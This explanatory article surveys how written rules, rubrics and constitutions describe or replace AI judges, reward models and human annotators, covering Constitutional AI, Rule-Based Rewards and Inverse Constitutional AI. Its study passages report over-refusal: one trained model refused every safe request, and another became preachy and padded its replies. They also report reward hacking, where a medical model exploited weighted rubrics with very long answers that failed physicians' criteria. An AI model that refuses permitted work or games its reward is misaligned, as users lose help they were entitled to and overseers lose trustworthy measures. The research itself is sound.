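# Written rules as an interpretable and editable description of AI judges, reward models and human annotators

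## What does it mean to describe a judge by written rules?

Developers of AI language models often need to know which of two answers is better. People make some of these judgments and AI models make the rest. The judgments affect what a language model learns and where it stands in public rankings, but the reasons behind them are usually hidden in thousands of recorded choices or in the numerical weights of a neural network. Since about 2022, researchers have been trying to state those reasons as short rules in ordinary language that a person can read, test and change.

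### One verdict in three forms

Skywork, which develops models that score AI answers, demonstrates its software with a question about apples. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more, and splits them all equally among herself and her two siblings. How many does each person get? One answer divides 9 apples by 3 people and gets 3. The other leaves Jane out, divides 9 by 2 to get 4.5, and reports 4.

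The simplest record of the verdict is a *label*, which identifies the better answer but doesn't explain the choice. The person or AI model that gives the label is the *annotator*. The question, the two answers and the label make up a *preference pair*.

The same verdict can also take the form of two numbers. Developers train a *reward model* on many preference pairs so that it can give any single answer a score. The larger of two Skywork reward models gives the correct answer 0.56 and the wrong one −8.5, while the smaller gives them 13.7 and −9.2. Only the gap within each pair of scores carries meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical account of such data, the chance that an annotator prefers answer 1 depends on the difference between the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$:

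$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 9 means odds of several thousand to one. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the odds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy that developers fit to comparisons, and warns against reading its scores as absolute measurements.

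Finally, somebody can write the verdict down as a *rule*, a statement in natural language about what makes an answer better or worse (many papers say "principle"). The losing answer miscounts the people and turns 4.5 into 4, so the rule could be "prefer the answer with the correct final number", "prefer the answer that counts everyone in the question", or "prefer the answer whose conclusion follows from its own working". All three rules give the right verdict on this pair, so the pair alone is not enough to choose between them. Each rule includes a reason that the label did not contain, which whoever wrote the rule had to supply.

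An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to evaluate texts, with or without written criteria. A *constitution* is a list of rules that the judge receives as a whole. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, that the judge scores separately or together. Usage varies, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, reserve "constitution" for rules that apply to every prompt and "rubric" for criteria that fit a particular prompt or field. They acknowledge that the vocabulary is still changing.

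The labels matter because developers use them to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards the answers that score well. The resulting model is the *trained model* (the "policy" in most papers). Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also use labels to rank finished models by which model's answers visitors prefer.

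### Summarising, predicting and replacing

Written rules can summarise a judge's past decisions, predict what the judge would decide about new answers, or replace the judge, so that developers label data or train a model with the rules alone. The usual measure for the first two uses is *agreement*, the share of cases in which an AI judge using the rules gives the same verdict as the original annotator or model. A summary needs high agreement on pairs of answers the judge has already compared, while a prediction needs it on pairs that were not used to find the rules.

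Rules that summarize a judge's past choices well may predict new ones badly. Suppose that in every old pair the losing answer had both of the faults in Jane's second answer. All three candidate rules would then agree fully with the old choices, but they would give different verdicts on the first new answer that reached the right number through faulty steps. Reward models have the same weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the score that a reward model infers from comparisons as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", and written rules inferred from the same comparisons have no wider coverage.

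Rules that predict a judge's choices well can still be a poor replacement for the judge. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked replies to messages about self-harm. Some of them favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. The rule "prefer replies with a US hotline number" would summarise those annotators' choices and probably predict their next ones. But a model trained on that rule would give users in other countries a number that cannot help them. Training also moves a model towards whatever the rules reward, so it soon produces answers unlike those used to check the rules.

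### Rules that come first

In the best-known early systems, developers wrote the rules first and then built a judge to apply them, rather than writing rules to describe an existing judge.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 rules, which by their own account they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. For each comparison, they had the assistant write two replies to a prompt meant to provoke a harmful one, then showed both replies to a language model with one rule drawn at random. One rule asks for the reply "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They used the probability the model assigned to each reply as the label, which in the basic version of the method worked much better than rounding it to a yes or no. This produced 182,831 comparisons. They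 mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. The starting point for this training came from an earlier stage, in which the assistant criticised and rewrote its own replies under similar rules.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. The rules replaced human annotators for harmlessness but did not summarize how those annotators judged. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions, whereas Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that engaged with the question and explained its objections. They therefore did not want the rules to agree closely with the old labels. In an early case of editing, the team also rewrote some rules to discourage over-reaction,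 because too much training made the assistant preachy and led it to pad its replies with stock reassurance. This seemed to help, judging by a reading of the outputs.

In Constitutional AI, the rules still reach the trained model indirectly, through a large set of labels and then a reward model. Mu and colleagues had reason to distrust this indirect route. Their annotators had detailed instructions for rating replies to safe and unsafe requests, yet the first model trained on the ratings refused every safe request in the test set. The instructions had not specified how often refusals should appear among the low-rated replies to safe requests. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a low-rated refusal, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training data.

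Rule-Based Rewards, their alternative, puts the rules into the reward directly. The researchers broke OpenAI's example safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The policy fixes which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request; a request that calls for outright refusal, for example, should get a brief apology and a statement of inability, with no moralising. The total reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ is then

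$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model that has learned only about helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is a probability derived from the grader's estimates, and $w_i$ is its weight. The team fitted the weights so that the total would put artificially generated replies in the order that the policy demands. With roughly 20 weights for each kind of request, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

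In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, 97.3% of the model's replies were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97.0% of safe requests. A model trained on corrected human safety labels produced no disallowed content but answered only 84.7% of safe requests, so training with the rules led to slightly less safety and far fewer needless refusals. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, so the same written rules make a different judge when a weak model applies them. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, and adds that it is harder to apply to subjective work such as writing a good essay.

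### How separate scores become one reward

Training needs a single number, so a rubric also needs some way of combining its criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared the two main options. In *explicit aggregation* a judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad c_j \in \{0,1\}$$

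The researchers' explicit sums gave a weight of 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole list and gives one rating from 1 to 10, with no fixed weights. Implicit aggregation gave better results overall in their medical and scientific tests. Explicit sums are easier to inspect and control, but the researchers found them brittle and the weights hard to tune.

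One source of the trouble is that credits add up, so meeting other criteria can make up for missing the essential one. In a rubric with one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two, scores 1.9 out of 2.9. So does an answer that misses the essential criterion and meets everything else. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses negative weights for faults, but these do not remove the problem, because an answer still earns credit for each fault it avoids. Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may leave a wider gap between its scores for "met" and "not met" on one criterion than on another, which gives the first more effect on the reward.

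Training a model against a weighted sum can teach it to exploit these openings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a small model trained this way to give medical advice. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which asks that the referral not be buried in text. Regrouping the same criteria without rewording them, so that each group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. An AI judge did the scoring on both measures, and the pattern did not hold in writing and dialogue, where judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one. For medicine,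 though, the experiment is good evidence that the way criteria are combined is part of a rubric's content, since two teams could agree on every criterion and still build judges that reward different answers.

### Rules recovered from behaviour

The opposite approach starts with an existing judge and looks for rules that fit it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) has a language model propose rules from which an AI judge can reconstruct annotators' choices. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for a rubric that makes an AI judge agree with a trained reward model. A recovered rule can be false because it is a claim about how a person or model decides. This kind of error doesn't arise for rules that developers write first to express what they want, although those rules may be unwise or the judge may misapply them.

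Written rules are useful partly because people can read them. Training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and Bai and colleagues observe that no one can feasibly summarise their combined effect, even when developers publish them. Rules are also easy to change. When a safety policy shifts, a developer can rewrite a sentence and run the judge again, whereas relying on labels might mean collecting new ones. A model that has already been trained will still need more training. The same rules can also be given to a different judge, and Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric improved judges of every size they tried, the smallest most of all. Rules transfer less well between prompts, since a single generic list for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each one. Developers are evidently using the idea, as Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical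 reports for several large Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.

The doubts apply more strongly to recovered rules. Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data, so a short list must leave some decisions out, and a different list might have fitted equally well. Ordinary words are also ambiguous. The meaning of "helpful" depends on who is asking and why. Shan and Shao cite work in which scores for such qualities matched human consensus only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4), even when the judge had descriptions of each level of quality.

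A rule can also match a judge's verdicts without describing what produced them. A rule is *faithful* if the judge's decision depended on what the rule describes. "Prefer the answer with the correct final number" matches both Skywork models' verdicts about Jane's apples, but it would match them equally well if their scores had depended only on the oddity of 4.5 apples turning into 4. In that case, editing the rule would change the description but not how the reward model scores answers.

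## How can a language model infer rules from people's choices?

The most direct way to find the rules behind people's choices is to show a language model the choices and ask it to explain them. The model can easily produce explanations, so most of the work is discarding the bad ones. Findeis and colleagues formalized this task as the Inverse Constitutional AI problem and wrote an algorithm for it. The algorithm reverses Constitutional AI by starting with the labels and looking for the rules behind them.

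Given a set of preference pairs with original labels $p_o$, the task is to find the constitution $c$ that solves

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \text{ s.t. }\ |c| \le n\,\}$$

Here $p_M(c)$ stands for the labels that a language model $M$ gives the same pairs when it is given the constitution $c$, and $|c|$ is the number of rules. Without the limit $n$, a constitution could contain a separate rule for every pair, which would reproduce the labels without summarising them. The labels also depend on $M$, so the best constitution for one judge may not be the best for another.

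### From labelled pairs to a short list

Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm looks for a good constitution in five steps.

A language model first reads one pair of responses at a time, with the preferred one marked, and proposes several candidate rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. Each rule starts "Select the response that...". The researchers use two prompts. One asks for likely rules, and the other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers, so that the model has to name a fault. In early trials, a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule. Rules that name a fault are useful when annotators reward a flaw, such as padding.

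Because the model works on each pair separately, it proposes nearly the same rule many times. The second step therefore groups similar rules. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and the k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the rules into clusters. The third step keeps one randomly chosen rule from each cluster.

The fourth step tests the remaining rules. A language model rereads each pair of answers together with a batch of rules. It gives a separate verdict, or *vote*, for each rule, stating which answer the rule favours or that the rule does not apply. The researchers compare the votes with the annotators' labels and count how often each rule was correct, incorrect or not relevant.

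In the last step, the algorithm drops any rule that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, along with rules that do not help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$, usually five. An optional second round of clustering stops near-duplicates from filling the list.

To measure agreement, the researchers give the finished constitution to an AI judge and tell it to follow the rules where they apply and choose at random otherwise.

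### Counting the votes

To illustrate the ranking, suppose there are ten pairs of answers and three candidate rules. A tick means the rule favours the answer the annotator chose, a cross means it favours the other answer, and a dash means it does not apply.

| Select the answer that... | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct − incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
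| is more detailed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| avoids a factual error | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| has a friendlier tone | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | – | ✓ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The ranking favours rules that apply widely, so the rule about detail comes first, even though it was wrong three times and the rule about errors was never wrong. The rule about tone drops out. The 10% threshold makes no difference here, because a rule relevant to a single pair already meets it. With 65 pairs, the threshold would remove any rule relevant to six or fewer.

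If $n = 2$, the constitution consists of the rules about detail and errors. These rules conflict on pairs 8 and 9, and the constitution doesn't rank them. A judge that prioritizes the rule about errors will reproduce nine of the ten labels, compared with seven for a judge that prioritizes the rule about detail.

The ranking also scores each rule separately. A fourth candidate, "select the more thorough answer", might pick the same answer as the rule about detail on every pair. It would then also score 4 and displace the rule about errors, leaving two rules that make the same choices. The clustering steps are meant to prevent this.

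If someone reversed all ten labels, every score would change sign. Only the rule about tone would remain, with a score of 2. Reversing the labels is a useful test of the whole method.

### Known rules and flipped labels

Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on artificial data based on rules they had chosen. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write sets of 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The rules for the *orthogonal* set are to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry, choices on which neither people nor models have a settled view. The rules for the *aligned* set are to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers. The *unaligned* set is the aligned set with its labels reversed.

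Without any rules, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with 38% of the orthogonal labels, all of the aligned ones and none of the unaligned ones. With the recovered constitutions, its average agreement over six runs was 87%, 92% and 84%, respectively. The researchers tested on the same pairs they had used to find the rules, so these figures show how well the rules summarize those choices, not how well they predict new ones. On the orthogonal set, agreement rose with the number of rules, from 52% with one rule to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three good rules would have been enough, but the algorithm did not reliably find all three until it could keep five.

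The best orthogonal constitution rightly selects the answer with a cat and the answer with lemon ice cream, but it selects blue T-shirts, although the stated rule was to prefer green. It matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would hardly be possible if the ten T-shirt labels favoured green. Those labels were probably reversed, in which case the algorithm correctly described the data but not what the researchers intended.

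The next experiment used human choices from AlpacaEval, a public set of 648 pairs of answers in which four people labelled each pair. For each of six runs, the researchers drew 65 pairs for finding rules and another 65 for testing them, and took the majority label for each pair. They then repeated the experiment with every label flipped, so that the answer most people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote all the constitutions, and both models used them to judge pairs. In a larger run, the researchers split all 648 pairs in half.

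| Labels | Test pairs | Judge | Agreement without rules | Agreement with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% |

The original labels are a weak test because GPT-4o's preferences already match most of the annotators' preferences. A judge that ignored its constitution would still agree with about 73% of the labels, so the rules may have contributed little to the 68% agreement. They may even have lowered it. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o concentrated on a few short rules where it would otherwise have made finer distinctions.

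On the flipped labels, a judge that ignored its constitution would score only 27%. The rise to 66%, on pairs not used to find the rules, must therefore come from the constitution. The best constitution for the flipped labels includes rules to select the answer that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" and the one with simpler, less engaging language. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same rules, still scored below chance on the 65 pairs, so it evidently could not follow them over its own preferences.

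Even so, the flipped test does not show that each of the five rules captures a separate reason. Reversing every verdict that GPT-4o gives without rules produces 72.3% agreement with the flipped labels, which is higher than with the constitution. The judge therefore needed to learn only that the worse answer wins. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary rules can put a model into an "opposite persona", which then rejects good answers for reasons not in the rules. This shortcut does not work on the orthogonal set, about cats and ice cream, where reversing the default verdicts gives 62% agreement, compared with 87% using the constitution. That set is therefore better evidence that the algorithm can find specific rules, although it is tiny and has no separate test pairs.

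Testing and filtering mattered most. When the researchers replaced those steps with a random choice among the clustered rules, agreement fell from 66% to 41% on the flipped AlpacaEval labels and from 87% to 52% on the orthogonal set. Removing the deduplication steps had mixed effects, though it raised agreement on the flipped labels to 70%. Repeating a rule may make a judge more likely to follow it when the judge would otherwise go against it.

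The constitutions also did better than a small reward model called PairRM, which reached 38% on the flipped labels after further training on the same few pairs. They worked to some extent with other judges too. The best flipped constitution raised the agreement of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 24% to 59% and that of Claude 3 Haiku from 37% to 60%. GPT-4o reached 70% with the same constitution.

All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure is weak evidence of what current models can do. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) reran the algorithm with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on AlpacaEval and two other collections of human choices. Average agreement on unseen pairs was 64.5%. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, but the result gives no sign that newer judges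 make a short list of rules much more accurate on ordinary human labels.

### Better candidates

Findeis and colleagues generate rules first and then cluster them. At about the same time, Timothy Kostolansky (2024) used the opposite order in his MIT master's thesis, also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*. He embedded 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's data on harmless answers, clustered them, and had GPT-4 Turbo name the rule behind ten pairs from each cluster. GPT-3.5-Turbo then applied the rule to 30 more pairs from the same cluster.

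The clusters followed the topics of the conversations, although they were meant to group pairs decided for the same reason. Average agreement ranged from 52% to 68% depending on the settings, and the best single cluster reached 83%. Kostolansky attributes such successes to topics that happened to suit one rule. In his words, "we discovered another, more expensive way to do LDA", a standard algorithm for finding topics in documents.

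He also built a test with known answers by relabelling 10,000 pairs, half with a rule about harmlessness and half with a rule about helpfulness. Nearly every cluster contained about equal shares of the two, so the clustering had not separated them. The test was partly to blame. Some rules were irrelevant to the pairs they were meant to decide, and often both rules picked the same answer, so the label could not show which one had been used. The same problem arises when two people choose the same answer for different reasons. He ends the thesis by proposing to write a rule for each pair and then cluster the rules, as Findeis and colleagues did.

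That order has its own weakness, because a rule based on one pair can be too specific to that pair. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the algorithm and found candidates such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The 10% threshold should eventually remove such a rule. By then, the random draw may already have chosen it to represent its cluster and discarded a more general rule, and no later step rewrites poor candidates.

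Henneking and Beger's first improved version prompts the model for more general rules and keeps the rule nearest the centre of each cluster. The second goes back to grouping pairs, but by the difference between the two answers, measured separately for content, style and sentiment. The model is then given three similar pairs together and proposes rules to cover them all. As a control, they also gave the judge unrelated rules, such as preferring cats to dogs.

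| Test data | Unrelated rules | Original algorithm | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten to follow five known rules | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| UltraFeedback, pairs with clearly different ratings | 47.0% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 56.6% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% |

The changes helped most on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers had kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. On Anthropic's data, which they did not filter this way, the changes made no difference, and the extracted rules beat the unrelated ones by only about four points. The two answers in Anthropic's pairs are often so similar that people also struggle to guess the label. Showing the model the UltraFeedback ratings when it proposed rules raised version 1's score from 73.8% to 76.8%, which suggests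 that a label alone omits useful information about how strongly the annotator preferred one answer.

Another limit, Henneking and Beger point out, is that the method cannot extract rules that depend on the request. For example, annotators may want a long answer to a coding question and a short one elsewhere. One response to this problem is to write a separate rubric for each prompt.

Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that a single explanation misses much of what goes into a complex decision. In their method, a language model plays several personas who debate why one answer in a pair won, and the rules are based on the competing reasons. An AI judge or a decision tree then applies the rules. On two benchmarks of creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, this predicted preferences better on average than methods that only had the model deliberate or that used rules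 without the debate. AI annotators also preferred the resulting constitutions. The gain in prediction is stronger evidence than the AI annotators' preference, because a debate is likely to produce reasons that appeal to a language model whether or not they influenced the original annotators.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives rules from reasons that people themselves gave. But when participants rated rules one at a time, they showed no significant preference between these rules and rules from Inverse Constitutional AI.

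Clifford and colleagues' version, ICAI+, repairs weak candidate rules directly. It tries each rule on up to 100 labelled pairs and soon drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a rule is only slightly better than chance, a language model rewrites it using examples where the rule succeeded and examples where it failed. The rewritten rules apply more widely and are somewhat more accurate, but the judge's average agreement with human labels rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, which is within the margin of error.

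ICAI+ helped more with the problem that arose on pairs 8 and 9 of the invented example. To see how much the judge adds to a constitution, Clifford and colleagues replaced it with a majority vote over the rules. With rules from the original algorithm, the majority vote agreed with human labels 60.7% of the time, about four points less than the AI judge, and the two methods gave the same verdict on only 73% of pairs. With ICAI+ rules, the majority vote reached 64.6%, almost level with the judge, and the two agreed with each other on 78% of pairs.

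This suggests that an AI judge compensates for vague or narrow rules by choosing which ones matter and by using its own preferences. Some of the agreement that researchers credit to a constitution therefore comes from the judge. Better rules reduce the judge's share, but a judge and a vote count that still differ on more than a fifth of pairs are in effect applying different standards. All these methods also depend on a language model or a person to propose the right reason, so other researchers start from statistical features of the answers.

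### Testing one rule at a time

Someone who only wants to know what a dataset rewards can skip the constitution and look at the votes for each rule. Findeis and colleagues did this to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, hand-picked those that looked like faults or quirks, and tested them on more than 13,000 pairs.

The rule to select the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs and matched people's choices on 57% of those. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of AlpacaEval pairs but matched 73% of the choices on those. Some rules matched most of the relevant choices in one dataset but fewer than half in another. Preferring neutrality to information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM, a collection of conversations that often concern controversial subjects, but only 41% of those in Chatbot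 Arena.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of testing into a public toolkit. For each pair of answers, an AI annotator decides which one shows more of a trait, such as confidence or use of bold text. The toolkit compares these judgments with human labels to measure which traits people favor. It can also compare them with artificial labels that always select one model's answers, to measure how that model differs from others. The Inverse Constitutional AI algorithm can propose traits, but the published experiments mostly use a list the researchers compiled by hand.

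The main measure is called *strength*. It multiplies the share of pairs to which the trait is relevant by Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. The order of the answers is random, so chance agreement is one half. If a trait gives $c$ correct and $w$ incorrect votes over $N$ pairs, then

$$\text{strength} = \underbrace{\left(2\,\frac{c}{c+w}-1\right)}_{\text{kappa}} \times \underbrace{\frac{c+w}{N}}_{\text{relevance}} = \frac{c-w}{N}$$

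A rule's strength is thus its number of correct votes minus its number of incorrect votes, divided by the number of pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks rules by the same difference, without the division. The three rules in the invented example have strengths of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2.

In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, visitors most rewarded structured formatting (strength 0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.11). Conciseness had a strength of −0.09. These effects are modest. For formatting, votes that matched the visitors' choices outnumbered the others by 17 in every 100 pairs.

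Another dataset, MultiPref, contains labels from experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo for the same pairs. All three favoured verbose answers, but experts did so less strongly (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples) than non-experts (0.37 in both samples) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.38). Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI annotators may rely on simpler heuristics. If so, rules about style will describe an AI judge more completely than they describe an expert.

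The toolkit gives much larger numbers when it compares two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. Meta released one version publicly in April 2025, while Chatbot Arena tested an experimental version around the same time. Some users noticed that the two behaved differently. The experimental version was no longer accessible, but the Chatbot Arena team had published its answers, so Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the two sets of answers.

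The arena version was more verbose with a strength of 0.97, meaning its answer was wordier in at least 97 of every 100 pairs. It also used more bold and italic text (0.96), had a more enthusiastic tone (0.95) and engaged more actively with the user (0.95). It tended to use less formal language (−0.37). Visitors to Chatbot Arena already tended to prefer longer answers with more formatting in 2024, so the arena version offered more of what they rewarded. The comparison describes in readable terms how the leaderboard model differed from the downloadable one, but it cannot show whether Meta intended to match visitors' preferences.

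## How can statistical features be turned into rules?

Feedback Forensics mostly tests traits that its developers listed by hand, so it can miss preferences they didn't think to look for. The alternative is to derive the list from the data. A statistical model first finds ways the two answers in a pair regularly differ. A language model then describes each difference, or *feature*, in words, and a regression estimates how much annotators reward it.

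### A list fixed in advance

An early attempt to describe preferences by weighted features still used a fixed list. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built a reward model from 13 questions about an answer, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or is too long. A language model answered each question with a number from 1 to 10, and the researchers added the answer's length as a fourteenth feature. They put all the features on a common scale and fitted a weight $\lambda_c$ to each one, so that the weighted differences between two answers would predict which one people chose:

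$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c\,(r_{1c} - r_{2c})\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r_{1c}$ is the first answer's score on feature $c$. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a readable sum in place of a neural network's score.

The researchers fitted the weights to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between answers from an AI assistant. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights went to helpfulness (0.246), enough detail (0.235) and factual correctness (0.187). With Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model from Google, the weight on helpfulness fell to 0.037 and the weight on readability went from 0.184 to −0.120. The human labels were the same in both cases, so the weights depend on the scorer as well as the annotators. Many of the features also overlap, so weight can shift from one to another with little effect on the regression's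 predictions.

When Go and colleagues used the Flan-T5 version to pick the best of 16 answers, Claude 2 judged its pick better than a random one 74% of the time. Using helpfulness as the only feature only lowered this to 71%, even though calling an answer "helpful" explains little about why it won.

The list had no features for refusals, jokes or bullet points. If annotators reward one of these, a model with a fixed list must either miss the preference or attribute it to a listed feature that often occurs with it. The paper ends by suggesting that language models might discover the features as well as score them.

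### Finding the differences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to discover features. Its method, WIMHF, starts with an embedding model that turns each answer in a pair into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a list, $e_\Delta$, that represents how the two differ. The individual numbers in this list have no readable meaning.

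A *sparse autoencoder* makes the list readable. This small neural network learns 32 patterns of difference that recur across the dataset, and it has to describe every pair using only a few of them:

$$e_\Delta \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with about four of the } z_j \text{ not equal to zero}$$

Each pattern $d_j$ is the same for every pair. The size of the feature value $z_j$ measures how strongly a particular pair shows the pattern, and its sign indicates which answer shows it more. During training, the network compresses each difference into 32 values, sets all but the largest (about four per pair) to zero, and rebuilds the original 1,536 numbers from what remains, adjusting the patterns to reduce the error. Because so few patterns are available for each pair, the error is lower when a pattern captures a common difference, such as one answer using emojis and the other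 not.

The features are easy to name because each pair is limited to about four of them. Movva and colleagues compared the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard technique that also finds 32 patterns but uses all of them for every pair. On average across seven datasets, only 4.9 of the patterns from principal component analysis had descriptions that passed the test described below, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found a similar gap, 4 against 18, on another mixture of data in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*.

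Movva and colleagues chose to allow 32 features. When they allowed 128 on one dataset, they found 72 distinct features instead of 24, but also more near-duplicates. Across the seven datasets, the extra features did not help predict people's choices.

### Naming the differences

To name a feature, WIMHF shows GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature has a large value and asks what separates the two answers. It does this five times with different pairs to get five candidate names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and records which answer fits each name better, if either does. The correlation between these records and the feature's actual values is the name's *fidelity*. WIMHF keeps the name with the highest fidelity, but drops the feature if that correlation could plausibly be due to chance after correcting for testing many features.

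This test removes meaningless names but is easy to pass. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average over all 32 features was 0.33, so a name is only a rough guide to what the autoencoder found. Movva and colleagues recommend reading some of the pairs behind a feature before relying on its name. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 of the most predictive features and called all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

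The feature names also vary somewhat with the tools used. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and matched each feature to its nearest counterpart. Most of the matches they report are close, but one pairs a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with a feature about brief answers that lack detail. As written rules, these would reward very different behaviour.

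### Weighing the differences

WIMHF uses the labels only in its last step. For each named feature, it fits a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

The term $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count between the two answers. Without this control, several features turn out to be proxies for length. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how much the feature matters when the two answers are equally long.

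One of the strongest features in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, is the use of prose instead of a list. Its coefficient, averaged over annotators, is −0.37. The regression measures features in standard deviations, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{-0.37} \approx 0.69$. An answer that otherwise had an even chance would win about 41% of the time.

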